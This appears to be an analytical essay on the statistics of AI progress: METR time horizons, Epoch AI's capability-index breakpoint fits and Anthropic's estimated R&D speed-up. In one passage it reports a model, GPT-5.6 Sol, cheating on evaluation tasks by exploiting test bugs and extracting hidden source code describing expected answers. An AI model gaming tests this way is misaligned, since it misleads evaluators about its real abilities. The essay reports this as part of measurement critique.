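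That rate would be a dramatic acceleration, but the scores behind it are imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower end would mean almost no progress since Claude Opus 4.5, and the upper end would mean a doubling every 19 days. Errors common to both models' scores would narrow this range somewhat. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

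The interval is wide because the suite has too few tasks that the newest models fail. If a model solves many of the longest tasks, the data show that its horizon is beyond them but give little indication of how far. The problem got worse in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR put at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

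The suite has so few tasks at the top that one extra success can matter a great deal. The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that, given the logistic curve, a new model needs to solve only one more task to stay on the exponential trend, and that the trend is therefore almost a product of the method. The weakness at the top is real, but the conclusion about the trend goes too far, because the logistic curve converts test results into horizons and does not determine how quickly developers release models with better results.

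The horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, released to selected partners in June 2026, depends on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same setup, counting as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually scores such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Scoring them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out removes the data for several long tasks and gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

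How METR scores cheating can bias a trend even if it applies the same rule to every model. If newer models cheat more, counting cheating as failure mainly lowers the newest scores, and counting it as success mainly raises them. The rule would matter much less if older models cheated as often as newer ones.

### What a fitted trend does with an uncertain last score

Least squares uses a single number for each model, so it can't represent a score that is only a lower bound. In its ordinary form, it also gives scores with wide and narrow intervals the same weight. Kwa and colleagues found that weighting the scores differently barely changed the trend, but their data ended in early 2025, when the intervals were similar in width. Measured in doublings, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 2.6 times as wide as the one for o3. Weighting each score by the inverse of its variance would therefore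 give o3 nearly seven times the weight of Claude Opus 4.6. The fit would be steadier, but the models most relevant to recent acceleration would have little influence on it.

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of six record models' time horizons gives a doubling time of 114 days. The models are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 (at about 6 hours) and Claude Opus 4.6. The first three scores come from the January table and the others from after the March correction. With the uncorrected scores for the two Claude Opus models, the doubling time would be 108 days, so the correction lengthened it by about a week.

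The table adds Claude Mythos Preview to these six at different points in its interval, then adds GPT-5.6 Sol with Mythos Preview held at 16 hours. The last column gives the acceleration, in doublings per year per year, from a quadratic fit to the same data.

| Newest model in the fit | Horizon used, hours | Doubling time, days | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 114 | +0.2 |
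| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 | 129 | −2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 | 111 | +0.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 55 | 88 | +7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 | 130 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 | 93 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 270 | 77 | +9.1 |

Whether the quadratic shows acceleration or slowing depends on which value within Mythos Preview's interval is used. The doubling time at the end of the record lengthens to 286 days if the score is 8.5 hours and shrinks to 42 days if it is 55 hours. The straight line's doubling time varies less, but it still ranges from 88 to 129 days. These extremes somewhat exaggerate the uncertainty because they change only one model's score, whereas an easier or harder set of tasks would shift several models' scores together.

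The doubling time ranges from 77 to 130 days depending on how GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is scored. In a fit restricted to record models, the scoring rule also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol is included. With a horizon of 11.3 hours, it does not beat Mythos Preview, so it would be left out and the doubling time would return to 111 days. With a horizon of 71 or 270 hours, it would be the newest record and have the highest leverage of the recent models.

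Entering "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 pulls the line down if the true horizon is longer. Leaving Mythos Preview out is not neutral either, because its score is hard to measure precisely when the model is strong. Statisticians call such a score censored and use a different rule for it. An ordinary score favours lines that pass close to it. A lower bound L instead contributes the probability that a model on the fitted line would score above L,

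P(score > L) = Φ((ŷ − L)/σ),

where ŷ is the line's prediction on that date, σ is the typical scatter around the line, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and scores and bounds are logarithms. If the line already passes well above the bound, the probability is close to 1 and the bound has no effect. If the line passes below it, the bound pulls the line up.

In the example, the line through the first six models predicts a horizon of 14 hours on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A lower bound of 16 hours would pull the line up slightly and shorten the doubling time a little. The bound would provide hardly any evidence of acceleration, because 16 hours is close to what a steady trend predicts. It would not rule out acceleration either, because a horizon of 50 hours would also satisfy it.

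For Mythos Preview, 16 hours marks the point beyond which METR considers its suite unreliable. The true horizon could be lower, since METR's interval extends down to 8.5 hours, so the score is not strictly censored at 16 hours. A better analysis would carry the full uncertainty of each score into the trend. METR's resampling partly does this, since each new sample of tasks changes all the horizons and METR then refits the trend. That widens the interval around the doubling time, but the central estimate still treats every score as equally informative.

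### Longer tasks in November 2026

The time-horizon series then had few new scores for several months. Metavert read METR's data in early October and lists 8 May 2026 as the last logged update. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

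METR updated its measurements on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities are still growing exponentially, which on a logarithmic scale is steady growth rather than acceleration. Results were weaker on the more open-ended work, where METR staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

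The same article states that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original headline figure was seven months, which METR also gave in its 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Four months is close to the January estimate for models since 2023. Someone comparing a new doubling time with "the original trend" could therefore find a large acceleration or none, depending on whether they used seven months or four.

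Longer tasks should make the newest horizons more precise, but they also change the test again. In January, a revised suite shortened the doubling time since 2024 by 20 days without any new model. To separate AI progress from changes in the suite, METR has to score the same models on both sets of tasks and fit the same window to each. Even then, a more precise score for one frontier model would reduce the uncertainty at only one end of the trend. METR's November study of Anthropic, covered in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, measured the company's speed-up on a different scale, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

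## How the breakpoint is chosen in a piecewise fit

To choose the breakpoint in its piecewise fit to the ECI, Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and kept the one that fitted best, 8 April 2024. The index grew almost twice as fast after that date. Epoch AI also published the underlying scores, so anyone can check how much the result depends on the date, the models and the shape of the curve.

### From 149 models to one date

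Epoch AI normally leaves models released before 2023 out of the index because few benchmark scores exist for them. For this analysis, it included models released from December 2021 to December 2025, 149 in total, and then kept only the 17 that set a record.

For each candidate date τ, Epoch AI fitted two straight segments that meet at τ:

y = a + bt + δ · max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + δ after it, so the speed-up ratio is (b + δ)/b. Candidate breakpoints range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the dates, because a breakpoint at the edge would leave one segment with only one or two models. Least squares fits a, b and δ for each candidate, and the chosen breakpoint is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. With the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, the slopes are 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85.

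The 5,000 candidate breakpoints amount to several per day, but the date of the breakpoint is far less certain than that spacing suggests. A single straight line fitted to the 17 published scores has a squared error of 237.

| Breakpoint | Squared error | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | 216 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 1.61 |
| 1 October 2023 | 169 | 7.2 | 14.3 | 1.98 |
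| 1 January 2024 | 151 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 1.93 |
| 8 April 2024 | 138 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| 1 July 2024 | 145 | 8.7 | 16.2 | 1.85 |
| 17 December 2024 | 181 | 9.6 | 17.8 | 1.85 |

Under a common rule, the 95% range includes every date whose squared error is less than about 1.36 times the minimum, which here gives July 2023 to January 2025. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI instead drew new datasets at random from the original models, found the records in each and repeated the search. The middle 90% of the breakpoints ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the middle 90% of the ratios from 1.3 to 3.1. The ratio in the table hardly changes for breakpoints between October 2023 and December 2024, so most of its uncertainty must come from which models are in the sample rather than from the date.

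### The first models in the window

Only six of the 17 record models came out before the breakpoint. Four of them, Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5, came out in the 14 weeks between December 2021 and March 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The earliest scores are also the least precise. For example, Megatron-Turing NLG's score is 110, with a 90% interval from 94 to 127. Epoch AI advises caution with individual scores from before 2023, but reports that leaving those models out does not substantially change its conclusions.

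The published scores support the existence of a break, but the estimated size of the speed-up depends on where the window starts. If the window starts in January 2023 and the breakpoint stays at 8 April 2024, the slopes are 10.6 points a year before the breakpoint and 16.0 after it, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The first record model in that window is LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023 with a score of 109. It counts as a record only because the window leaves out GPT-3.5, which had scored 119 a year earlier. GPT-4 scored 126 less than three weeks after LLaMA-65B, so the fit begins with a steep rise that never happened at the frontier.

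Starting with GPT-4 instead removes that rise. The slope before the breakpoint drops to 2.7 points a year, the slope after it is 16.2, and the ratio is 6. All three windows agree on recent growth to within a point a year and disagree about what to compare it with. (Epoch AI would also have to recalculate the index for each window, which would shift the scores a little.)

Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on an earlier version of the data. With models from 2023 onwards, they found a ratio of 1.95 in April 2024. Including older models gave a ratio of about 1.7 in mid-2024.

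### Testing for a break after searching for one

A fit with a breakpoint always has a smaller squared error than a straight line, because it can bend. Epoch AI therefore compared the two with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which add a penalty for each fitted number:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k and BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where n is the number of points, RSS the sum of squared errors and k the number of fitted values. Lower is better. The straight line has k = 2 and the broken line k = 4, since the date counts as one value. The break lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts these differences into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of a break.

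Those odds are too high for so few points, because the AIC's penalty is correct only for large samples. A standard small-sample correction adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1), where n is the number of points and K is the number of fitted values, including the error variance. The correction is 1.8 for the straight line and 5.5 for the broken one, so the broken line's AIC advantage shrinks from 5.2 to about 1.6, or odds of roughly 2 to 1.

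Epoch AI also resampled the 17 record models 2,000 times, and the broken line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. If progress had been steady and the 17 scores bent by chance, most resamples would bend too, so these percentages are not the probability that the break is real.

An ordinary significance test asks how often chance would produce so large a change of slope on a given date. The F statistic compares the error that the break removes with the error that remains:

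F = (237 − 138) / (138/14) ≈ 10.

If someone had named 8 April 2024 in advance, an F above 4.6 would be significant at the 5% level, and an F of 10 would have a p-value of about 0.007. But Epoch AI chose the date because F is largest there, so the usual theory does not apply. Even under steady growth, random scatter makes the line seem to bend most at some date, and the search picks that date. More fundamentally, the theory assumes that every fitted parameter has a true value even if there is no effect, but a breakpoint has no true date if the slope never changes.

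The statistician Robert Davies worked out a way to deal with this in papers from 1977 and 1987. As the candidate date moves, the test statistic traces a curve, and the question becomes how likely the curve is to rise above the observed maximum anywhere. It can start above that level or cross it later, so the probability is at most the sum of the two. For a small sample with unknown error variance, a form that goes back to Harold Hotelling gives

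P ≤ p + (L/π)(1 − R²)^((n − 4)/2).

Here p is the ordinary two-sided p-value, and R² is the share of the straight line's squared error that the break removes, 0.417 in this case. L measures how much the candidate fits differ. If the bent part of the fit is written as a vector with one entry per model, L is the total angle the vector turns through as the break date moves across the search range. L is zero for a single fixed date and about 3.6 radians for these 17 dates. The second term is therefore 1.15 × 0.583^6.5 ≈ 0.035, and the bound is about 0.04.

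Searching for the breakpoint raises the p-value from 0.007 to as much as 0.04. The break is still significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly, because the largest F must now exceed about 9.3 rather than 4.6.

The econometrician Donald Andrews's more general sup-F test, published in 1993, also computes F at every candidate date. It compares the largest value with the distribution it would have if nothing had changed. Candidate dates near either end of the record must be excluded, or the critical value grows without limit. For a change in one coefficient, with the first and last 15% of the data excluded, the 5% threshold in large samples is nearly 9 instead of 3.8. Andrews's tables do not apply directly to a bend in a trend line, because neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so an analyst would simulate straight lines with the actual release dates and record the largest F in each.

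Both methods correct only for the search over dates. The calculation above still assumes that the errors are independent and have the same spread, but the four oldest scores scatter much more than the recent ones. It also doesn't account for the choice of window or the selection of records.

### A jump, a pause or a faster slope

Epoch AI required its two segments to meet, so the fit cannot show a sudden jump in level. If progress jumped once and then continued at its old speed, the fitted line could follow the jump only by climbing towards the new level over a longer period, which would look like faster growth.

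Suppose growth across the 17 models had been perfectly steady except for a one-off jump of J points in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini. Given the models' release dates, the best continuous fit would put the breakpoint in January 2024, eight months before the jump, and the slope would be about 0.68J points a year higher after the breakpoint than before. A 6-point jump would look like a lasting increase in the growth rate of about 4 points a year. The example also shows that an event can be the cause even if the breakpoint falls before it.

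The next table shows how other shapes fit the actual scores. Each of the three shapes with a break has four fitted values, including a date chosen by search or, for the jump and the pause, a gap between two successive record models.

| Shape | Squared error | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 10.9 points a year | 237 | 48.8 |
| 8.3 points a year, then 15.5 from 8 April 2024 | 138 | 43.6 |
| Steady 8.8 points a year, with a jump of 7.3 points between o1-mini and o1 | 147 | 44.6 |
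| Steady 15.7 points a year, with a pause between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 89 | 36.1 |

The jump fits almost as well as the change of slope, although it involves no lasting speed-up. The pause fits much better than either. It has two parallel lines, with the later one 15.9 points below a continuation of the earlier one. That gap represents about a year of lost progress. Consistent with a pause, Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year after GPT-4 and scored only 0.8 points higher.

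On this reading, progress stalled in 2023 and then returned to its earlier speed. This reading relies heavily on the four oldest models, because the slope before the plateau comes only from them and GPT-4. It is also the best of several shapes tried on the same 17 points, so part of its good fit may be due to chance. Still, a ratio of 1.85 could arise even if AI is not improving faster now than it did before GPT-4. The 2023 plateau also produced most of the speed-up in the four-model example from METR's data.

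A fit that allows both a jump and a change of slope is a fairer way to test which occurred. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight kinds of curve forecast, including one with separate lines for reasoning models and all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the first were o1-preview and o1-mini. On three of four measures, Epoch AI found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast.

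In a later analysis using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models gained 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The slower rate depends on the window, however, because the line for the other models starts with GPT-4 and so includes the plateau. The best score rose by 0.3 points in almost a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the next year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model either. Growth therefore also picked up among models without reasoning, and the ratio of 14 points a year to 11 is only 1.3. One weakness of the 11-point rate is that it connects two models instead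 of fitting a line, but it makes reasoning a less complete explanation of the speed-up.

### Two breakpoints in METR's series

Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. Epoch's table contains 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, with scores from METR's older task suite. A two-segment fit to the logarithms of their horizons reproduces the result. The horizon doubles 1.8 times a year before October 2024 (about every 200 days) and 2.6 times a year after it (about every 139 days).

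Another analyst, who also fitted two segments to METR's record models, put the break around February or March 2024. To check the result, the analyst repeated the fit several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but at least one in twenty fell at the beginning of 2023 or earlier. This check understates the uncertainty because estimates from samples that share four-fifths of their data differ only about half as much as estimates from independent samples would, at least when the estimate responds smoothly to the data.

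The two dates are about seven months apart, but they do not contradict each other. In the fit to Epoch AI's table, moving the breakpoint from October to late February raises the squared error by 27%, which is less than the 44% increase that the rule for a 95% range allows with 15 models. The version of the test may also matter, because the two GPT-4 versions score nearly the same on METR's January 2026 suite, which lengthens the flat stretch before 2024 and pulls a fitted breakpoint earlier.

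Uncertainty about the date of the break makes its cause hard to identify. A break in February 2024 would precede the first reasoning models by more than half a year, while one in October would follow them by a few weeks. As the September jump shows, even a precisely estimated breakpoint could be months away from the event that caused it.

### Was progress faster in 2026?

A breakpoint can be chosen without a search. Someone who wants to know whether AI progress was faster in 2026 than in earlier years can fix the break at the end of 2025. This avoids picking the most favourable date, but they still have to choose a starting date for the comparison.

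The ECI record rose from 154.7 on 11 December 2025 to 167 on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. That is 12.3 points in 266 days, or 16.9 points a year. If the baseline starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, at 130.0, the earlier rate is 24.7 points in 539 days, or 16.7 a year, and the speed-up ratio is 1.0. If it starts with o1 in December 2024, at 142.7, the earlier rate is 12.0 points in 359 days, or 12.2 a year, and the ratio is 1.4.

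Reasoning models arrived in the six months between those starting points. A baseline from June includes the jump as part of normal progress. If the baseline starts in December, it begins just after the jump, with a model that was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, and that high first score makes the earlier period look slow.

The scores in this example come from two editions of the index. The 1 September edition, which did not yet include GPT-6 Astra, gives the record for December 2025 as 155.1 instead of 154.7. The latest record in that edition is 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The table compares three endpoints. Its first two rows use only the 1 September edition, and the last repeats the calculation above.

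| End of the recent period | Points a year since 11 December 2025 | Ratio, baseline from June 2024 | Ratio, baseline from December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 15.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 September 2026 (no newer record) | 10.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 16.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Moving the endpoint by two days in September can turn an apparent slowdown into steady growth or a speed-up. Ending the measurement on the day of a new record makes recent growth look faster, because it leaves out the wait for the next record, while ending it the day before a release makes recent growth look slower.

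A fitted line is less sensitive to both endpoints. Epoch AI fitted its line for reasoning models to 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026. The line predicts 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8 for the next record model. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, well inside that interval, so up to September 2026 the index shows no clear departure from its trend since the first reasoning models.

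Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November is harder to interpret. The same line predicts about 168 for that month, with an upper limit of about 174. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November report on a new Bayesian method for calculating the index, so the trend and the new score may not be on the same scale.

Changing the method can move the newest scores most, because Epoch AI still anchors the scale to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If a new method found the gap between those two to be 10% smaller relative to the other gaps, a model 24 points above GPT-5 would gain 2.7 points even if its results stayed the same. Ratios of slopes within one edition would not change, but a slope calculated from a starting score in one edition and an ending score in the other would look too steep.

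### How soon a doubled rate would show

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly a search for breakpoints would detect a future acceleration. They simulated models whose capabilities rise along a straight line until a chosen date and then along a steeper one, and benchmarks whose difficulty rises steadily. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then calculated capabilities from the scores alone, searched for the best breakpoint, and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

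With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Detecting fourfold and eightfold accelerations took only slightly less time. Noise mattered far more than the size of the acceleration. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

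In the example settings, the noise in a model's capability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the paper's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart on that scale and 20 apart on the ECI, so the standard deviation is about 1.2 ECI points. Real record models since February 2024 have scattered around their trend by about 1.6 points, which is not much more. The number of useful models is less realistic. The example has 60 models a year for ten years, all close to a common trend until the acceleration begins. In Epoch AI's data, about seven models a year set a record after April 2024, and most of the others were well below the frontier.

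The method also raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Epoch AI's short summary of the paper includes the two-to-three-month figure but not the false alarms. The two results are connected because, soon after a breakpoint, the new slope is estimated from so few models that chance alone can push the ratio past the threshold.

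The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose the chance of a doubling in some period is 10% and the method never misses one. With a false alarm rate of 38%, an alarm would be correct 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. They also suggest that sequential testing techniques, which control the error rate as new data arrive, could make it more reliable.

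## How Anthropic's estimated speed-up changed as models were added

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI. It combines public benchmarks with the company's internal ones and can include models that Anthropic has not released, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Between April and November 2026, published estimates of the AECI's speed-up ratio ranged from 1.5 to 4.3, partly because they used different breakpoints and partly because they included different models in the fit.

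### One new model and two ratios

Anthropic published its first estimates of the speed-up in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes Anthropic's tests of the model. The AECI scores of Anthropic's best models had until then risen along a nearly straight line, but Mythos Preview scored well above it. Anthropic estimated the change in growth rate with the breakpoint at different earlier models, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports these results.

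| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by ten weeks hardly changes the earlier rate but more than doubles the later one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the later segment covers 134 days in the first row and only 61 in the second. Suppose that scores rise b points a year and that the newest model lands J points above this trend, d years after the breakpoint. A straight line from the trend at the breakpoint to the new model then gives

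speed-up ratio = 1 + J/(bd).

The ratio grows without limit as the breakpoint approaches the new model. In a later statement about Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rose 13.6 points a year. With those values, the formula gives 3.6 for a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, 2.2 for one at Claude Opus 4.5, and 1.4 for one a year before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own ratios differ somewhat, as expected from a regression that also fits other models, but they follow the same pattern.

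The slope of 67.4 points a year is a particularly poor guide to future growth because a single model, Mythos Preview, determines nearly all of it. The slope also amounts to 11.3 points over 61 days, whereas Forecasting AI Futures read a gain of only about 8 points off Anthropic's chart. Mythos Preview is a large improvement by either figure, but Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

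The earlier growth rate is less certain than the table suggests. The 13.6 points a year in the statement about Claude Opus 4.7 came from a line through eight frontier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing the later rate of 28.8 by 13.6 instead of 15.5 would raise the ratio from 1.86 to 2.1, even though Anthropic's recent rate of improvement would be the same.

Claude Opus 4.7 was evidence against a general speed-up. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, but it scored only 1.0 point above the old line. This did not lower the estimated ratio, because Anthropic's calculation uses only models that advance its frontier, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. If the formula's straight line were fitted to both models, the ratio with a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from 2.2 to 1.6.

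Forecasting AI Futures cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. That would be a reason to leave Claude Opus 4.7 out, because a smaller model is weak evidence of how much the best models have improved. But if the larger tier explains the jump, it is fairer to compare each Opus model with the one before it, and that comparison showed no clear speed-up by April.

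### Catching up with the frontier or moving it

A second objection to the April estimate was that it covered only one company. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. On such a scale, Mythos Preview could have brought Anthropic level with other laboratories without speeding up the overall frontier.

Forecasting AI Futures did not verify Naam's analysis and suspects it contains errors. Naam used a Claude Opus model for the conversion, and the score shown for Claude 3 Opus does not match the public one, although most of the other scores do. The conversion is also hardest for Mythos Preview, where it matters most, because that model scored higher than any earlier Anthropic model that could have been used to calibrate it.

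Even a perfect conversion, if it only shifts and stretches the scale, would change every Anthropic slope by the same factor and leave the speed-up ratio the same. It could therefore show that Mythos Preview was no better than rival models, but not that Anthropic had failed to speed up.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose the frontier rises steadily by 15 points a year and one company stays 6 points behind it. If the company then closes the gap in six months, it gains 13.5 points in that time, or 27 a year. Its speed-up ratio is 1.8, while the frontier's is 1.0. This difference can last only until the company catches up. If it keeps growing faster than 15 points a year after that, it becomes the frontier, so the frontier speeds up too.

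The opposite can also happen. If the leading company gains 10 points a year and a rival 10 points behind gains 20, the rival takes the lead after a year. The frontier's growth rate then doubles although neither company has sped up.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect when the revenues of several companies are added together. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If OpenAI kept growing 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, total growth of 4.7-fold in 2025 would be followed by 6.1-fold growth in 2026. The change in shares could explain a large part of the acceleration, but not all of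 it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered an explanation of Mythos Preview that suggests Anthropic was not just catching up to the frontier. He expected a new generation of much more capable models at two companies, Mythos at Anthropic and a model called Spud at OpenAI, mainly because of larger or better pretraining. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.) If several leading companies improve their pretraining at about the same time, the frontier should rise too. But a larger pretraining run could produce a single jump, so his explanation does not require a lasting increase in growth.

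The public ECI was still on trend in September 2026. But a speed-up inside Anthropic would show up late in the index, which includes models only after outsiders can test them. If Anthropic's best models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 and continue to do so, the public frontier will have to rise faster too.

Claude Fable 5.2's November record may already show this. It was 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5's June record, a rate of roughly 27 points a year, but some of the gain may come from Epoch AI's new way of calculating the index.

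### Adding models that nobody outside could use

Later system cards gave estimates based on more models. In September, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Both figures are lower than the 1.86 from April. On 5 November, METR published a higher estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff.

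METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is close to the April estimate of 1.86, but the evidence is much stronger. In April, the period after the breakpoint lasted about four months, and its high growth rate depended mainly on Mythos Preview. By November, the period covered a year and included several newer models.

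Some of those models were available only inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included new, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022.

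The added models help show whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or part of faster growth. In April, the two would have looked almost the same. If Anthropic had since October 2025 been improving at 1.9 times its old rate of 13.6 points a year, its best model would have been about 6 points above the old trend in early April. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. By October 2026, the faster growth would put Anthropic's best model about 12 points above the old trend, whereas a single jump followed by growth at the old rate would leave it about 6 points above.

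They are harder to tell apart by a fitted ratio than by the scores. For example, suppose scores rise by a steady 13.6 points a year from March 2024, with an additional jump of 5.8 points in April 2026. A continuous two-segment fit to evenly spaced scores, with a breakpoint in October 2025, gives these ratios.

| End of the fitting window | Ratio produced by the jump alone |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | 1.6 |
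| April 2027 | 1.4 |
| October 2027 | 1.2 |

The ratio of 1.7 from the Haiku 5.5 card is therefore close to what a single jump would produce. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump, but argues that the internal models rule it out. The higher ratio favours a lasting speed-up, as does its rise when newer models were added. But 1.6 is inside METR's interval, so the ratio alone does not rule out a single jump. The scores of Models 2, 3 and 4 are a better test, because the two explanations predict levels about 6 points apart by October.

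Including unreleased models removes the bias caused by public models lagging behind a company's best work, but it can introduce others. Three of the four unreleased models that The Indian Express mentions are from the last few months of the record. If an analyst adds every strong internal model from the recent period but few from earlier years, the recent period has more chances to set a record by luck.

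The models' dates also need to be consistent. If older models are dated by their release and the newest ones by the end of training, the recent period looks too short. Compressing a year's gain into ten months would raise the growth rate by 20%, enough by itself to turn a ratio of 1.6 into 1.9. Analysts can avoid this error by using the end of training for every model, or they can check how the result changes when they shift the newest dates by the typical delay between training and release.

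### Why the true ratio could be higher or lower

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the fitted interval because it allows for problems that a confidence interval around a ratio of slopes leaves out.

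The estimated speed-up also depends on the earlier growth rate. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration. If the earlier rate was 20% below a more typical one, comparing the recent rate with the typical one would lower the estimated speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.5 times. More scores from 2026 would not fix this, because they would not show whether the earlier rate was typical.

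METR also describes the result as two years of historical progress in one year. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani quote a version that compares the past year with the period from October 2023 to October 2025. That baseline starts five months earlier than the one in METR's overall judgement. If progress was slower in those five months, including them lowers the baseline rate and increases the estimated speed-up.

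Another problem is that the AECI favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Developers can train models directly on tasks with checkable answers, so scores on them may rise faster than general usefulness. Anthropic's internal benchmarks add a further risk, because the company may optimise its models for them more than for Epoch AI's.

The estimate of 1.9 may also be too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reposting of METR's summary, lists signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and evidence that the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. If progress was still speeding up within the past year, the average rate since October 2025 would be lower than the rate at the end of that period.

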